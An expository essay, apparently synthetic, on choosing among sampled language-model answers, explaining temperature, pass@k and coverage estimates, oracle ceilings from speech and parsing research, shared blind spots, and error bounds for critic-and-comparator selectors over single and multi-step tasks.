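# Shared Blind Spots of Language Models and the Limit They Set on Choosing Among Samples

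## Generating candidates and choosing among them

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question or a bug report, it produces an answer piece by piece, and running it again on the same input usually produces a different answer. Sometimes the second answer is right when the first was wrong. Many AI systems therefore collect several answers, from one model or several, and use a second procedure to choose which one to return.

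Choosing among samples can't give a better answer than the best sample. A blind spot is a task on which a model almost never produces a right answer, however many times it runs. Models from different companies may share blind spots. Measuring how common blind spots are requires some vocabulary, part of which predates language models.

### Why the same model gives different answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and everything generated so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because each draw becomes part of the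 input to the next, two runs that differ in one early token can produce very different texts.

A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance enters. The softmax formula that Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, give divides every logit by T before anything else happens. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with scores of 5, 3 and 0:

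| Temperature | Token A (score 5) | Token B (score 3) | Token C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 25.4% | 5.7% |

A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it. At T = 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so eight runs all give the same answer.

At any temperature above zero, the softmax gives every token some probability. Truncated sampling removes that guarantee. Nucleus sampling, its best-known form, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, discards the rest and rescales. With a threshold of 95%, token C is discarded at temperature 1, because A and B together hold 99.4% of the probability. At temperature 2 they hold just under 95%, so C stays. An answer that needs token C at that point is therefore impossible at temperature 1 but only unlikely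 at temperature 2. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used the 95% threshold throughout their tests of Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI.

The best temperature depends on how many samples are drawn. For one small version of Codex it was 0.2 with a single sample and 0.8 with a hundred, because variety helps when only one sample has to succeed. The best temperature also seems to depend on the task. Wu and colleagues took a competition problem that asks how many zeros a certain nested sine function has, and drew 1,024 answers from a small open model, Qwen3-4B, at each of several temperatures. Two answers were right at T = 0.7 and none at T = 0.9. The counts alone are weak evidence, since if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 answers would still be wrong about one time in seven. The reasoning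 in the answers strengthens the case, because both correct answers reduced the problem to a simpler equation and counted its solutions, and no answer at T = 0.9 did this.

It is therefore more useful to count successes for each proposer, meaning a model together with its prompt and sampling settings, than for each model.

### From eight patches to one

Suppose a calendar library crashes when adding one month to 31 January, because there is no 31 February. A model reads the bug report and the code and writes a patch, a small set of edits meant to fix the bug. Eight runs produce a candidate pool of eight patches, so k = 8. Only patches 3 and 6 fix the bug. Of the others, one prevents the crash but returns a wrong date, one works for 31 January but not for 31 March, and the remaining four fail in other ways.

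Something now has to choose, without knowing which two are good. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, describe a selector in two stages. First comes a critic, which looks at one patch at a time and accepts or rejects it. Each patch faces one or more critic calls, and a single rejection removes it. Say that three patches fall here, including the one that hid the crash, and that both good patches are among the five survivors. (Had none survived, the system would have returned nothing.)

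The second stage is a comparator, which takes two patches and picks the better one. The five surviving patches make ten pairs, and the comparator runs three times on each pair, for thirty calls in total. The majority vote decides each pair. The system returns the patch that wins the most pairings, known in voting theory as the Copeland winner. The user gets a working fix if the winner is patch 3 or patch 6.

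Neither stage has to be very reliable on a single call. One critic call rejects a bad patch with probability c, and the comparator prefers a good patch to a bad one with probability 1/2 + σ, where σ is its edge over a coin toss. Repeated calls can turn a small edge into a dependable choice, provided they do not all make the same mistake. A critic can also reject good patches. The simplest version of the theory in Sunkaraneni and colleagues assumes that it never does, but they present this as a sufficient condition, not a description of real critics.

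This kind of selector was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. Choosing among eight patches per bug from the small model GPT-5.4 nano, it solved 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 67.0% for a single attempt. Hidden tests scored the final patch, and the selector had no access to their results.

Another selector, majority vote, returns the most common answer. It works well for arithmetic, where five of eight runs may agree on a number, but does little for code patches, because two correct patches seldom match line for line. It also fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

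A reward model is a network trained on examples of better and worse answers to score new answers, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score. A model used as a judge is an ordinary language model, without this special training, prompted to grade one candidate or compare two. The critic and comparator above can both work this way.

Tests and proof checkers evaluate candidates mechanically. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, so a selector has almost nothing left to do. A test suite is weaker because it catches only the faults its writers thought to test for.

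A router chooses a model instead of an answer, sending each query to the model that seems most likely to do well. A cascade runs a cheap model first and moves to a stronger one when confidence is low. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, puts routers, votes and cascades in one class because their output is always an answer that one of the member models gave. The class excludes systems that write a new answer from several drafts.

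The proposer's own probabilities can serve as a crude selector. In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, their set of 164 short programming problems, using a version of Codex with extra training on self-contained functions. One sample per problem solved 37.7% of the problems. With a hundred samples per problem, choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, and choosing with the unit tests solved 77.5%. The log-probability rule therefore achieved less than a fifth of the improvement possible with a hundred samples.

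### Success probability, pass@1 and coverage

Three quantities describe how often candidates are correct. The success probability q is the chance that one sample from a given proposer is correct on a particular task. Pass@1 is the average of q over all the tasks in a benchmark, which is the share of tasks that a single sample solves on average. Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one of k candidates is correct. Papers also call it pass@k or oracle best-of-k, and it equals the score a perfect selector would get.

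For one task the arithmetic is short. A single sample fails with probability 1 − q, so k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − q)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. Coverage is the average of that expression over tasks. Chen and colleagues print three example problems with Codex's success rate on each, and these rates show how differently tasks respond to more sampling:

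| Problem | q | At least one success in 8 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 0.9 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 0.775 | over 0.999 |
| Decode a string scrambled in groups of three | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.394 |
| Average | 0.358 | 0.605 | 0.798 |

The bottom row gives pass@1, then coverage at 8 and at 100 samples. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives the correct order for the calculation, which is to work out the chance for each task and then average. Averaging first and putting 0.358 into the formula would give a coverage of 0.97 at eight samples, when the true figure is about 0.60, because extra successes on an easy problem don't make a hard one more likely to be solved.

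In practice nobody knows q. What an experimenter has is a count: n samples on a task, of which s were correct. The standard estimate of the chance that k samples contain a correct one, which Chen and colleagues popularised, is

1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the calendar bug, n = 8 and s = 2. To estimate the chance that a pool of only k = 4 patches would contain a good one, count the ways to pick four patches from the eight, which is C(8, 4) = 70. The picks with no good patch in them all come from the six bad ones, and there are C(6, 4) = 15. The estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.786.

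Chen and colleagues showed that the simpler method, estimating q as 2/8 and computing 1 − 0.75^4 = 0.684, gives results that are too low on average, and that the gap does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. This method amounts to drawing four patches from the eight with replacement, so it may draw the same failure twice. The correct formula instead averages over all seventy groups of four different patches. Each group consists of four independent samples and so gives an unbiased estimate, and an average of unbiased estimates is unbiased. The proof in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) rests on this argument.

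The same paper proves that no unbiased estimate exists when n is smaller than k, so eight patches are too few for an unbiased estimate of coverage at a hundred. The n samples must also be independent draws from the same proposer on the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluations that put the number of test cases into the formula instead of the number of attempts, which gives a figure unrelated to repeated sampling. Attempts that build on one another also break the condition, for example when the model sees its first patch fail before it writes the second.

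### Where the perfect selector comes from

Speech recognition researchers have long scored systems as if they chose perfectly. In *The N-Best Algorithm* (1989), Chow and Schwartz proposed that a recogniser should pass a ranked list of likely sentences to slower programs that used more knowledge to pick one. In their sample list, the top guess was "Set charts which resolution to five", and the correct sentence, "Set chart switch resolution to high", came fifth. The scheme was practical only if the list reliably included the correct sentence, so they measured how often it did. With a simple statistical grammar, the correct sentence was among the top 24 for 99% of 215 test sentences. Without a grammar, it was missing from the list about a fifth of the time.

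Speech researchers still measure this way. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) uses the word error rate of the best transcript on each list as the limit and scores each method by how much of the distance to that limit it covers. The limit is 4.44% with 16 candidates and 3.53% with 128.

In *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, Charniak and Johnson (2005) applied the same method to parsing, the task of working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. They had a parser produce its 50 most probable analyses of each sentence and trained a second program, the reranker, to choose among them. On a scale where 100 is full agreement with human annotators, the parser's first choice scored 89.7 and the reranker's choice 91.0. A perfect chooser would have scored 96.8 with all 50 candidates and 94.8 with only ten.

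Earlier work on classifiers, programs that assign one of a few labels to an input, also used the word "oracle" for the perfect chooser. In *Decision Templates for Multiple Classifier Fusion*, Kuncheva, Bezdek and Duin (2001) compared about 25 ways of combining classifiers with an "oracle" that is right whenever at least one classifier is right. On satellite images of soil and crops, with the largest training set, the best single classifier reached 80.6% accuracy, the best real combination 84.6% and the oracle 90.5%. They interpreted the gap between the best single classifier and the oracle as the potential of the pool. Chen credits this oracle as the source of the ceiling he applies to groups of language models.

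The word "potential" may be too generous, because chance alone can produce a high oracle score. In the same experiments, the oracle reached 97.6% on a speech-sound task where the best real combination reached 78.0%. But with that task's two labels and ten classifiers, independent random guesses would include the right label 99.9% of the time. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017), a paper on guessing a writer's mother tongue, warns of this inflation and adds a stricter score that counts the right label only if it is among the few with the most votes.

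Coverage for language models has the same weakness wherever guessing is easy. Eight random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 90% of the time. Even whole-number answers can be guessed if the pool is large enough. When Wu and colleagues sampled 13,312 answers per problem, correct final numbers appeared on problems that had looked unsolvable, but GPT-5 checked the reasoning and judged them to be guesses. A patch that has to pass hidden tests is much harder to get right by luck, so coverage is easier to trust on software repair than on a multiple-choice exam.

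## Why a selector cannot exceed what is proposed

If all eight patches for the calendar bug are wrong, the system returns a wrong patch, however good its critic and comparator are. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The output is a member of the candidate pool.
2. The selector does not change what the proposers generate.
3. No member of the pool is correct.
4. Therefore the output is wrong, and it would have been wrong with any other selector.

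Premises 1 and 3 are enough to show that this particular output is wrong. The second half of the conclusion needs premise 2, because without it a better critic could have led to a different pool that contained a good patch. Applying the argument to every task in a benchmark shows that no selector can score higher than coverage.

A system can exceed the ceiling only if at least one of the premises is false for it. Premise 1 is false if the system edits a candidate or writes a new answer from several drafts. Premise 2 is false if the proposer receives the critic's objections before the next round or is trained on the selector's choices. More samples, a reworded prompt, new tools or an additional model leave premises 1 and 2 in place but may make premise 3 false.

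Some systems already solve nearly every problem for which they propose a correct answer. *Breaking Diffusion* (2026) describes one that refines drafts of a solution over several rounds, using a score called the energy to decide whether each new draft replaces the current one. After 128 model evaluations on a set of hard mazes, it solved 73.0% of them, and a correct draft had appeared at some point on 73.9%. Replacing the energy with a perfectly accurate score would therefore have added less than one percentage point, because on nearly all the mazes it failed, the system never produced a correct draft.

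### The floor and the remainder

Drawing more samples is the simplest attempt to make premise 3 false, and whether it works depends on q. Lemma 2 of Sunkaraneni and colleagues takes (1 − q)^k, the chance that k independent samples all fail, averages it and splits the result in two:

P(no correct candidate among k) = E[(1 − q)^k] = P(q = 0) + E[(1 − q)^k ; q > 0]

E stands for an average, and the last term counts only the cases in which q is above zero. In those cases, (1 − q)^k shrinks towards zero as k grows, but where q is zero it equals 1 for every k. So as k grows, the last term, which measures sampling misses, approaches zero and leaves P(q = 0) as the floor.

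The average is over a variable Z, which represents whatever the k samples have in common. The lemma assumes the samples are independent once Z is fixed. Suppose the system that repairs the calendar library searches the code once and puts the files it finds into the prompt for all eight runs. One time in five, the search misses the file with the date arithmetic, and then no run can fix the bug. Otherwise each run succeeds with probability 0.5. A single run therefore succeeds 40% of the time.

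If each of the eight runs did its own search, their 40% chances of success would be independent, and all eight would fail only 1.7% of the time. Because they share one search, all eight fail 20.3% of the time, and adding more runs cannot bring that figure below 20%. A good average success rate can therefore hide a blind spot, which is why averaging is the last step in both the lemma and the coverage calculation.

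Z follows from a fairly mild condition. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the same formula from de Finetti's theorem. If the order of the attempts doesn't affect their probabilities, and the attempts could in principle continue forever, the theorem guarantees that they behave as if someone had first drawn a hidden success rate and then tossed a coin with that bias for each attempt.

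How much Z contains besides the task has to be measured. Bay and Yearick looked at logs of a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answering 500 competition mathematics problems in five sessions, with 256 attempts per problem in each. The success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions. The correlation between attempts due to the session, rather than the problem, was about 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result covers only one model at one temperature, but it suggests that Z is little more than the task when the model, prompt and settings stay fixed. If so, the floor is the share of tasks on which q is zero. In a system with a shared search or plan, like the one above, Z contains more than the task.

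### Is the success probability ever exactly zero?

The lemma distinguishes q = 0 from q > 0, and a language model's q may never be exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that a softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so every finite answer that the generation rules allow has a nonzero probability too. Taken literally, this means the floor is empty wherever a correct answer exists and fits within the length limit.

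Truncated sampling can reduce the probability of some tokens to exactly zero. Besides nucleus sampling, a common form is top-k sampling, which *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) defines as keeping a fixed number of the most probable tokens.

Truncation can remove tokens that are not rare. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of the prompt "My name", after which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigns the word "is" a probability of 0.96. With a threshold of 95%, nucleus sampling keeps only "is", so the model can never write "My name was". In general, a threshold of p can remove a token with a probability as high as 1 − p. At a 95% threshold that is 5%, which is high for one token in a vocabulary of 50,000.

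But one missing token rarely makes a whole task impossible. Most bugs have many possible fixes, and q is exactly zero only if every fix needs a token that truncation removes at that point. Nobody can check this for patches or proofs, because nobody can list all the correct answers. The exception is temperature 0, where the output is deterministic and q is therefore either 0 or 1.

For someone with a limited budget, the difference between zero and almost zero may not matter at all. Consider a benchmark of 100 tasks. On 60 of them q is 0.5, on 20 it is 0.05, and on the last 20 it is 0.000001, or one in a million. The table gives the expected number of tasks in each group with at least one correct candidate:

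| Samples per task | 60 tasks, q = 0.5 | 20 tasks, q = 0.05 | 20 tasks, q = 0.000001 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 31.0% |
| 8 | 59.8 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 66.5% |
| 100 | 60.0 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 79.9% |
| 10,000 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 0.2 | 80.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 12.6 | 92.6% |

Coverage rises by about 0.3 of a percentage point between 100 and 10,000 samples. Yet the model can solve every task given enough samples, and ten million per task would solve practically all of them. An experimenter who stopped at 10,000 would see a flat line and might wrongly conclude that 20% of the tasks are beyond the model.

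Small real models also continue to find correct answers after many attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues drew 8,192 answers per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and at least one was right on each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 8,192 random guesses would almost surely include the right one. Their result on a hard graph-colouring task is more convincing, because a program has to check a whole colouring rather than a single number. On that task, an even smaller model from the same family solved 12% of the questions with one attempt and all of them with 2,048.

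### A threshold that depends on the budget

Blind-spot mass therefore needs a threshold, ε. For a single proposer, this mass is the share of tasks on which q is at or below ε. With several proposers, q has to be that low for every one of them. Wu, Xuan and colleagues similarly call a question accessible if its success probability exceeds ε. They add that n samples will rarely reveal a success probability far below 1/n.

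A simple way to set ε is to divide the chance of success that counts as negligible, say 5%, by the number of samples k. For a pool of eight, ε = 0.00625. The division by k works because k samples from one proposer contain a correct answer with probability at most kq. Setting ε = 1/k would be too high, since k samples with q = 1/k still succeed more than 60% of the time.

Under this rule, blind-spot mass depends on the sample budget, so a figure for it means little without the budget. For the 100-task benchmark, the mass is 20% at a budget of 8, 100 or 10,000 samples and zero at a million. With a single sample per task, ε is 0.05, so the middle group also counts as blind and the mass is 40%.

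The threshold also weakens the opening argument slightly. On a task in the blind-spot group, premise 3 now holds with a probability of at least 95% rather than with certainty. A blind-spot mass of 20% therefore limits a perfect selector to an expected score of 81% instead of 80%. This small change seems worth accepting because an experiment might be able to measure blind spots defined this way.

*Beyond Pass@k* defines Cover@τ as the share of tasks on which q is at least τ. Apart from tasks exactly at the threshold, Cover@τ and blind-spot mass at the same threshold add up to 100%. In the example, Cover@τ is 60% at τ = 0.1 and 80% at τ = 0.01. Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different Cover@τ curves if one solves many tasks occasionally and the other solves fewer tasks reliably.

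However, a small number of samples can't show the low end of that curve. As *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) explains, when the threshold τ is at most 1/k, the observed success rate reaches it exactly when at least one of the k answers is correct. With 20 samples, thresholds of 0.05 and 0.000001 therefore both give ordinary coverage.

### When many tasks have a small success probability

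The 100-task benchmark has only three levels of difficulty. If q varies more continuously, how quickly coverage approaches its limit depends on how many tasks have q close to zero.

In the favourable case there is a gap, so q is either zero or at least some minimum τ. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that the remainder in Lemma 2 is then at most e^(−τk). This bound shrinks exponentially with k, halving about every 14 samples when τ = 0.05.

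Without a gap, progress can be much slower. Suppose that, for small t, the share of tasks with q above zero but no greater than t is at most C·t^a, where C and a are positive constants. A small a allows many tasks to lie near zero. For large enough k, Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that the remainder is at most

C · (a ln k / k)^a + k^(−a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The proof divides the tasks at q = a ln k / k. Below that point, it counts every task as a miss, and the assumption limits how many there are. Above it, each task has at most a k^(−a) chance of escaping all k samples.

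An upper bound on the miss rate doesn't by itself show that sampling is slow, since the true rate could be much lower. Bay and Yearick work out the miss rate exactly for the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. It falls in proportion to k^(−a) once the number of samples, k, is large. Halving the miss rate then requires 2^(1/a) times as many samples, whereas in the favourable case it requires only a fixed number of additional samples.

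If a = 1/4, the share of tasks with q at or below t is t^(1/4). One task in ten then has q of 0.0001 or less, but none has q = 0, so the strict floor is zero. Even so, 29% of tasks have no correct candidate after 100 samples per task. That share falls to 14% after 1,600 samples and 7% after 25,600.

So the share of tasks still unsolved at a fixed budget includes both the floor and tasks that sampling missed by chance. In the 100-task benchmark, eight samples leave an average of 33.5 tasks without a correct answer. Twenty of these are the one-in-a-million tasks, and a few dozen more samples would solve most of the others.

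The same caution applies to SWE-bench Verified, where eight patches per task from GPT-5.4 nano covered 79.0% of the 500 tasks and left 105 uncovered. Sunkaraneni and colleagues treat the uncovered tasks as an estimate of "shared-blind-spot mass" when they describe the experiment's design, but elsewhere they call them "finite-budget proposal-coverage failures, including possible shared blind spots".

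The more careful wording is right because, by Lemma 2, the expected uncovered share is an upper limit on the floor, and with eight samples that limit can be very loose. For example, eight samples miss a task with q = 0.2 about 17% of the time, though such a task is hardly a blind spot. The word "shared" also needs care, because all eight patches came from runs of the same model. The abstract of the October 2026 revision is more cautious. It reports the 79.0% and says that more sampling cannot overcome some blind spots, but gives no number for them.

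### Adding the selector's mistakes

Real selectors fall short of coverage. For a single step, Sunkaraneni and colleagues combine all the ways to fail into one bound. Let each candidate face m critic calls and each pair r comparator votes. In the symbols used for the calendar example, where c is the critic's rejection rate on bad candidates and σ the comparator's edge, the probability of ending with a bad candidate is at most

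P(q = 0) + E[(1 − q)^k ; q > 0] + k² · (1 − c)^m · e^(−2rσ²)

These terms are the floor, the sampling misses and the selection error. The first two come from Lemma 2. For the third, suppose the pool contains at least one good candidate and critics never reject a good one. A particular bad candidate survives m independent critic calls with probability at most (1 − c)^m. It must then win a majority of r votes against a good candidate, where each vote favours the good one with probability at least 1/2 + σ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, the bad candidate wins with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). The pool contains fewer than k² such pairs, so the selection error is at most k² times the bound for a single pair.

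If no surviving bad candidate beats a good one, the tournament must produce a good winner. Suppose U bad candidates survive. Each good survivor has at least U wins because it beats all of them, while each bad survivor has at most U − 1 because it can beat only the other bad ones.

With eight candidates, c = 0.5, σ = 0.2, five critic calls per candidate and five votes per pair, the selection term is 1.34, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it exceeds 1. With ten critic calls per candidate instead of five, the term falls to 0.04. The 1.34 is partly due to the factor k², which overcounts the relevant pairs. Eight candidates form at most 16 pairs of one good and one bad candidate, and using 16 instead of 64 reduces the 1.34 to 0.34. A high bound is therefore not evidence that a selector works badly.

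Larger pools also need more checking. Going from 8 candidates to 80 multiplies the selection term by a hundred, and offsetting that at c = 0.5 takes seven more critic calls per candidate. P(q = 0) does not depend on the number of samples, critic calls or votes. For a task with many steps, the bound applies to each step and the errors can add up.

### A full pool does not reveal the right answer

Even when a proposer is very likely to pick a good move, a selector may have no information for telling good moves from bad ones. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove this in Proposition 1 with a simple example in which all but one of M possible moves are good and the proposer picks one uniformly at random. The selector has all this information and can examine any number of samples, but nothing indicates which move is bad.

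With M = 10, nine samples in ten are good, but a critic that never rejects a good move cannot learn to reject the bad one. For example, the samples look exactly the same whether or not move 5 is the bad one, so the critic must reject move 5 equally often in both cases. Because it never rejects move 5 when the move is good, it also never rejects it when the move is bad.

The comparator does no better. It should pick move 6 over move 5 more than half the time if move 5 is the bad one, and less than half the time if move 6 is. But it receives the same evidence in both cases, so it must pick move 6 equally often.

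When M = 2, each sample is good with probability 0.5, and eight samples contain a good move 99.6% of the time. But if the two moves are equally likely to be the bad one, every possible selector is right exactly half the time. That is no better than a single sample, so oracle-gap recovery is zero.

Majority voting does not contradict this, although it too uses only the samples. It relies on frequency, which is uninformative in Proposition 1 because all moves are equally common. When frequency is misleading, extra samples make the vote less accurate. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time, and scatters the rest over many other answers. A single sample is right 30% of the time. A vote among 100 samples is right only about 1% of the time, even though the right answer is almost certainly among them.

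In the logs of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, coverage reached 88% with 256 attempts per problem, while the vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. Bay and Yearick also found that the model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems where the right answer was in the minority but the wrong answers were too scattered to beat it.

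When frequency doesn't indicate which candidate is good, the selector needs another source of information, such as a proof checker or a test suite. If a check never rejects a good candidate and passes a bad one with probability at most ν, then as a critic it has c of at least 1 − ν. It can also serve as a comparator if it is run on both candidates and a coin toss decides when both pass. Given one good and one bad candidate, the good one wins with probability at least (1 − ν) + ν/2, so the edge σ is at least (1 − ν)/2. A check that passes one bad candidate in five therefore has an edge of at least 0.4, twice the 0.2 assumed above.

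A model acting as judge can also benefit from outside information. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept the pool of patches fixed and gave the selector more information about the code repository, it recovered more of the gap between pass@1 and coverage.

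## Tasks that need many correct steps

The selectors described so far choose among finished patches. A system can also choose as it works, by sampling several possible next edits, applying the best one, and sampling again from the changed code. Choosing at every step can make it feasible to complete a long task that a single run would almost never finish. But any step may lack a good candidate, and one such step can stop the whole run.

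### Useful moves and the committee protocol

Sunkaraneni and colleagues describe such a task as a series of states and moves. A state is a partial solution, such as the library's code after some of the edits, and a move turns one state into the next. Every state that can still lead to a correct solution has a rank, a whole number that measures how much work remains. The rank is zero when the solution is complete and never more than L.

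A useful move keeps a correct solution reachable and lowers the rank by at least one, so a system that makes only useful moves finishes in at most L steps.

Suppose the calendar library needs three edits. The first adds a function that returns the last day of a month, the second makes month addition call it, and the third does the same for year addition, which crashes on 29 February. After the first edit, every failing test still fails because nothing calls the new function yet. But the edit is useful because only two remain. Tidying a comment instead would be harmless but not useful, because all three edits would remain.

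This definition counts any step without progress as a failure. In software repair, however, a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, so a wrong move tends to waste time rather than make the task impossible. A system that can backtrack may therefore do better than the theory guarantees.

The committee protocol runs the two-stage selector from the calendar example once per step, to choose among moves instead of patches. At each state it draws k proposals, chooses one using m critic calls per proposal and r comparator votes per pair, applies it, and repeats from the new state. If the critics reject every proposal, the run fails. The success probability q is now defined for each state, as the chance that a single proposal drawn there is a useful move.

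### How the errors add up

Suppose that at every state the run reaches, the chance of a failed step is at most ε, whatever happened before. Then the run fails with probability at most L·ε. If no step fails, the rank reaches zero within L steps, so a failed run must contain at least one failed step among the first L. The chance of that is at most the sum of the chances that each step fails, which is at most L·ε.

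The steps need not be independent. The bound still holds if an early edit makes later ones harder to find, as long as ε also covers those harder states.

Putting the single-step bound from the previous section in place of ε gives

P(failure) ≤ L · [B + R + k² · (1 − c)^m · e^(−2rσ²)]

where B is the largest blind-spot floor at any reachable state and R is the largest sampling-miss term. Both are worst cases, so a single bad state can make the bound useless even if the run would seldom visit it.

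The selection term also grows with L. In the earlier example, with eight candidates, ten critic calls per candidate and five votes per pair, it was 0.04 for one step. Over 20 steps it grows to 0.84, which guarantees very little. Five more critic calls per candidate reduce the 20-step total to 0.03, but require up to 268 model calls per step and 5,360 for the run.

Extra critic calls are safe only if critics never reject a useful move. Sunkaraneni and colleagues also consider the case where each call wrongly rejects a useful move with probability at most γ. Making m calls per step can then add as much as mγ to the failure probability of each step. With γ = 1% and 15 calls, this adds up to 15 percentage points per step, which leaves no useful guarantee over 20 steps.

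Wrong rejections do the most harm when the pool has few useful moves. Losing one of four hardly matters. A lone useful move survives 15 independent calls 86% of the time, so 20 lone moves in a row all survive only 5% of the time.

### Twenty steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps and a perfect selector picks a useful move whenever the pool contains one. In the first case, q is 0.5 at every step. In the second, q is 0.000001 at one step and 0.5 at the other 19.

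| Method | q = 0.5 at all 20 steps | One step with q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| One unaided run | 1 in 1.05 million | 1 in 524 billion |
| Eight complete runs, perfect choice at the end | 1 in 131,000 | 1 in 66 billion |
| Eight proposals per step, perfect choice at each step | 92.5% | 1 in 135,000 |

In the first case, an unaided run succeeds with probability (1/2)^20. With eight proposals per step, a step fails only if all eight are useless, which has probability 1/256, so all 20 steps succeed with probability (255/256)^20. The run therefore fails 7.5% of the time, close to the L-step bound of 7.8%.

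The second and third methods both generate 160 moves, but choosing at the end almost always fails because a single run must contain 20 useful moves by luck. Choosing at each step almost always succeeds because the system can keep each useful move it finds and build on it.

Longer chains of ordinary moves need only a few more proposals per step. At q = 0.5, 12 proposals per step keep the failure rate below 7.8% over 200 steps, and 15 do so over 2,000 steps.

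If one required move is very unlikely, stepwise choice still multiplies the chance of success by almost four million, but that chance starts at 1 in 524 billion, so success remains very unlikely. The system needs about 693,000 proposals at that step for an even chance of proposing the move at least once. A reliable critic could at least show where the extra proposals are needed, by rejecting all of the first eight.

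The second case also assumes that every route to a solution includes the rare move. If another route avoids it, the first move of that route can also count as useful, which raises q at that state above one in a million. Tasks with many solutions are therefore less exposed to this problem than tasks with only one.

### Checking an answer is easier than judging a move

The 92.5% depends on recognising a useful move before the solution is complete. A test suite or proof checker for finished answers may not help with this. Proposition 2 of Sunkaraneni and colleagues describes a task whose finished answers are easy to check, but for which no fast critic of single moves can exist unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong.

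The task is circuit satisfiability, which means finding inputs that make a Boolean circuit output 1. The circuit takes inputs that are each 0 or 1 and combines them through AND, OR and NOT gates. Anyone can check a proposed answer by running the circuit. Finding one is NP-complete, so a fast general method could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

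If the system sets one input at a time, the rank is the number of inputs still to set, so every move lowers it. A move is useful exactly when some choice of the remaining inputs makes the output 1.

For any circuit ψ, we can build a larger circuit that outputs 1 if a new input x is 1 or if ψ outputs 1. A solution is always reachable at the start, because setting x to 1 works. Setting x to 0 is useful only if some inputs make ψ output 1, so a critic has to solve the original hard problem for ψ to judge that move.

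Even a very weak critic would be a breakthrough, because it would amount to a fast randomised method for an NP-complete problem. Suppose the critic never rejected a useful move and rejected a useless one only 1% of the time. After 110 independent calls, it would have rejected the useless move at least once with a probability of about two-thirds.

The larger circuit in the proof is trivial to satisfy, so a selector that prefers x = 1 never has to judge x = 0. The proposition therefore rules out a fast critic that works at every state of every circuit, but it doesn't establish how well critics do on the states that real tasks produce. In software, type checks and visible tests give some evidence about a partial repair, though they can't guarantee that it leads to a correct complete repair.

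Experiments have hardly tested this multi-step theory. Sunkaraneni and colleagues acknowledge that their 2026 experiments mostly tested choosing among finished answers, so the L-step bound and the figures for 20 steps are calculated rather than measured. Go programs have a longer record of choosing step by step, but their search method differs from the committee protocol.

### How a prior steers a search

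In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points. Google DeepMind built its Go program, AlphaGo, from two neural networks and a search. The policy network gives every legal move a probability, called its prior, and the value network predicts the winner. The search plays out promising moves and the likely replies that follow, then uses the results to revise its estimates.

Programs of this family decide what to explore next with a rule known as PUCT. In the form that KataGo's documentation gives, the search picks the move a with the highest value of

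Q(a) + c_PUCT · P(a) · √(Σ N(b)) / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of the playouts that went through move a so far, P(a) is its prior and N(a) is its number of visits. The sum counts the visits to all moves from the same position, and c_PUCT is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second part shrinks as a move collects visits, so a move needs good results to keep being chosen. An unvisited move has no results yet, so its score depends on its prior and the starting value the program assigns to it.

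Suppose c_PUCT is 1, nearly all visits have gone to one favourite move, and the program starts unvisited moves at a win rate ten percentage points below the favourite's. An unvisited move then gets its first visit when P·√N reaches roughly 0.1, where P is the move's prior and N is the total number of visits. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, that takes about a million visits. Random sampling from the prior would draw the same move about once in 10,000 attempts. The required number of visits grows with the square of 1/P, so under these assumptions the search takes much longer than random sampling to try a move with a very low prior.

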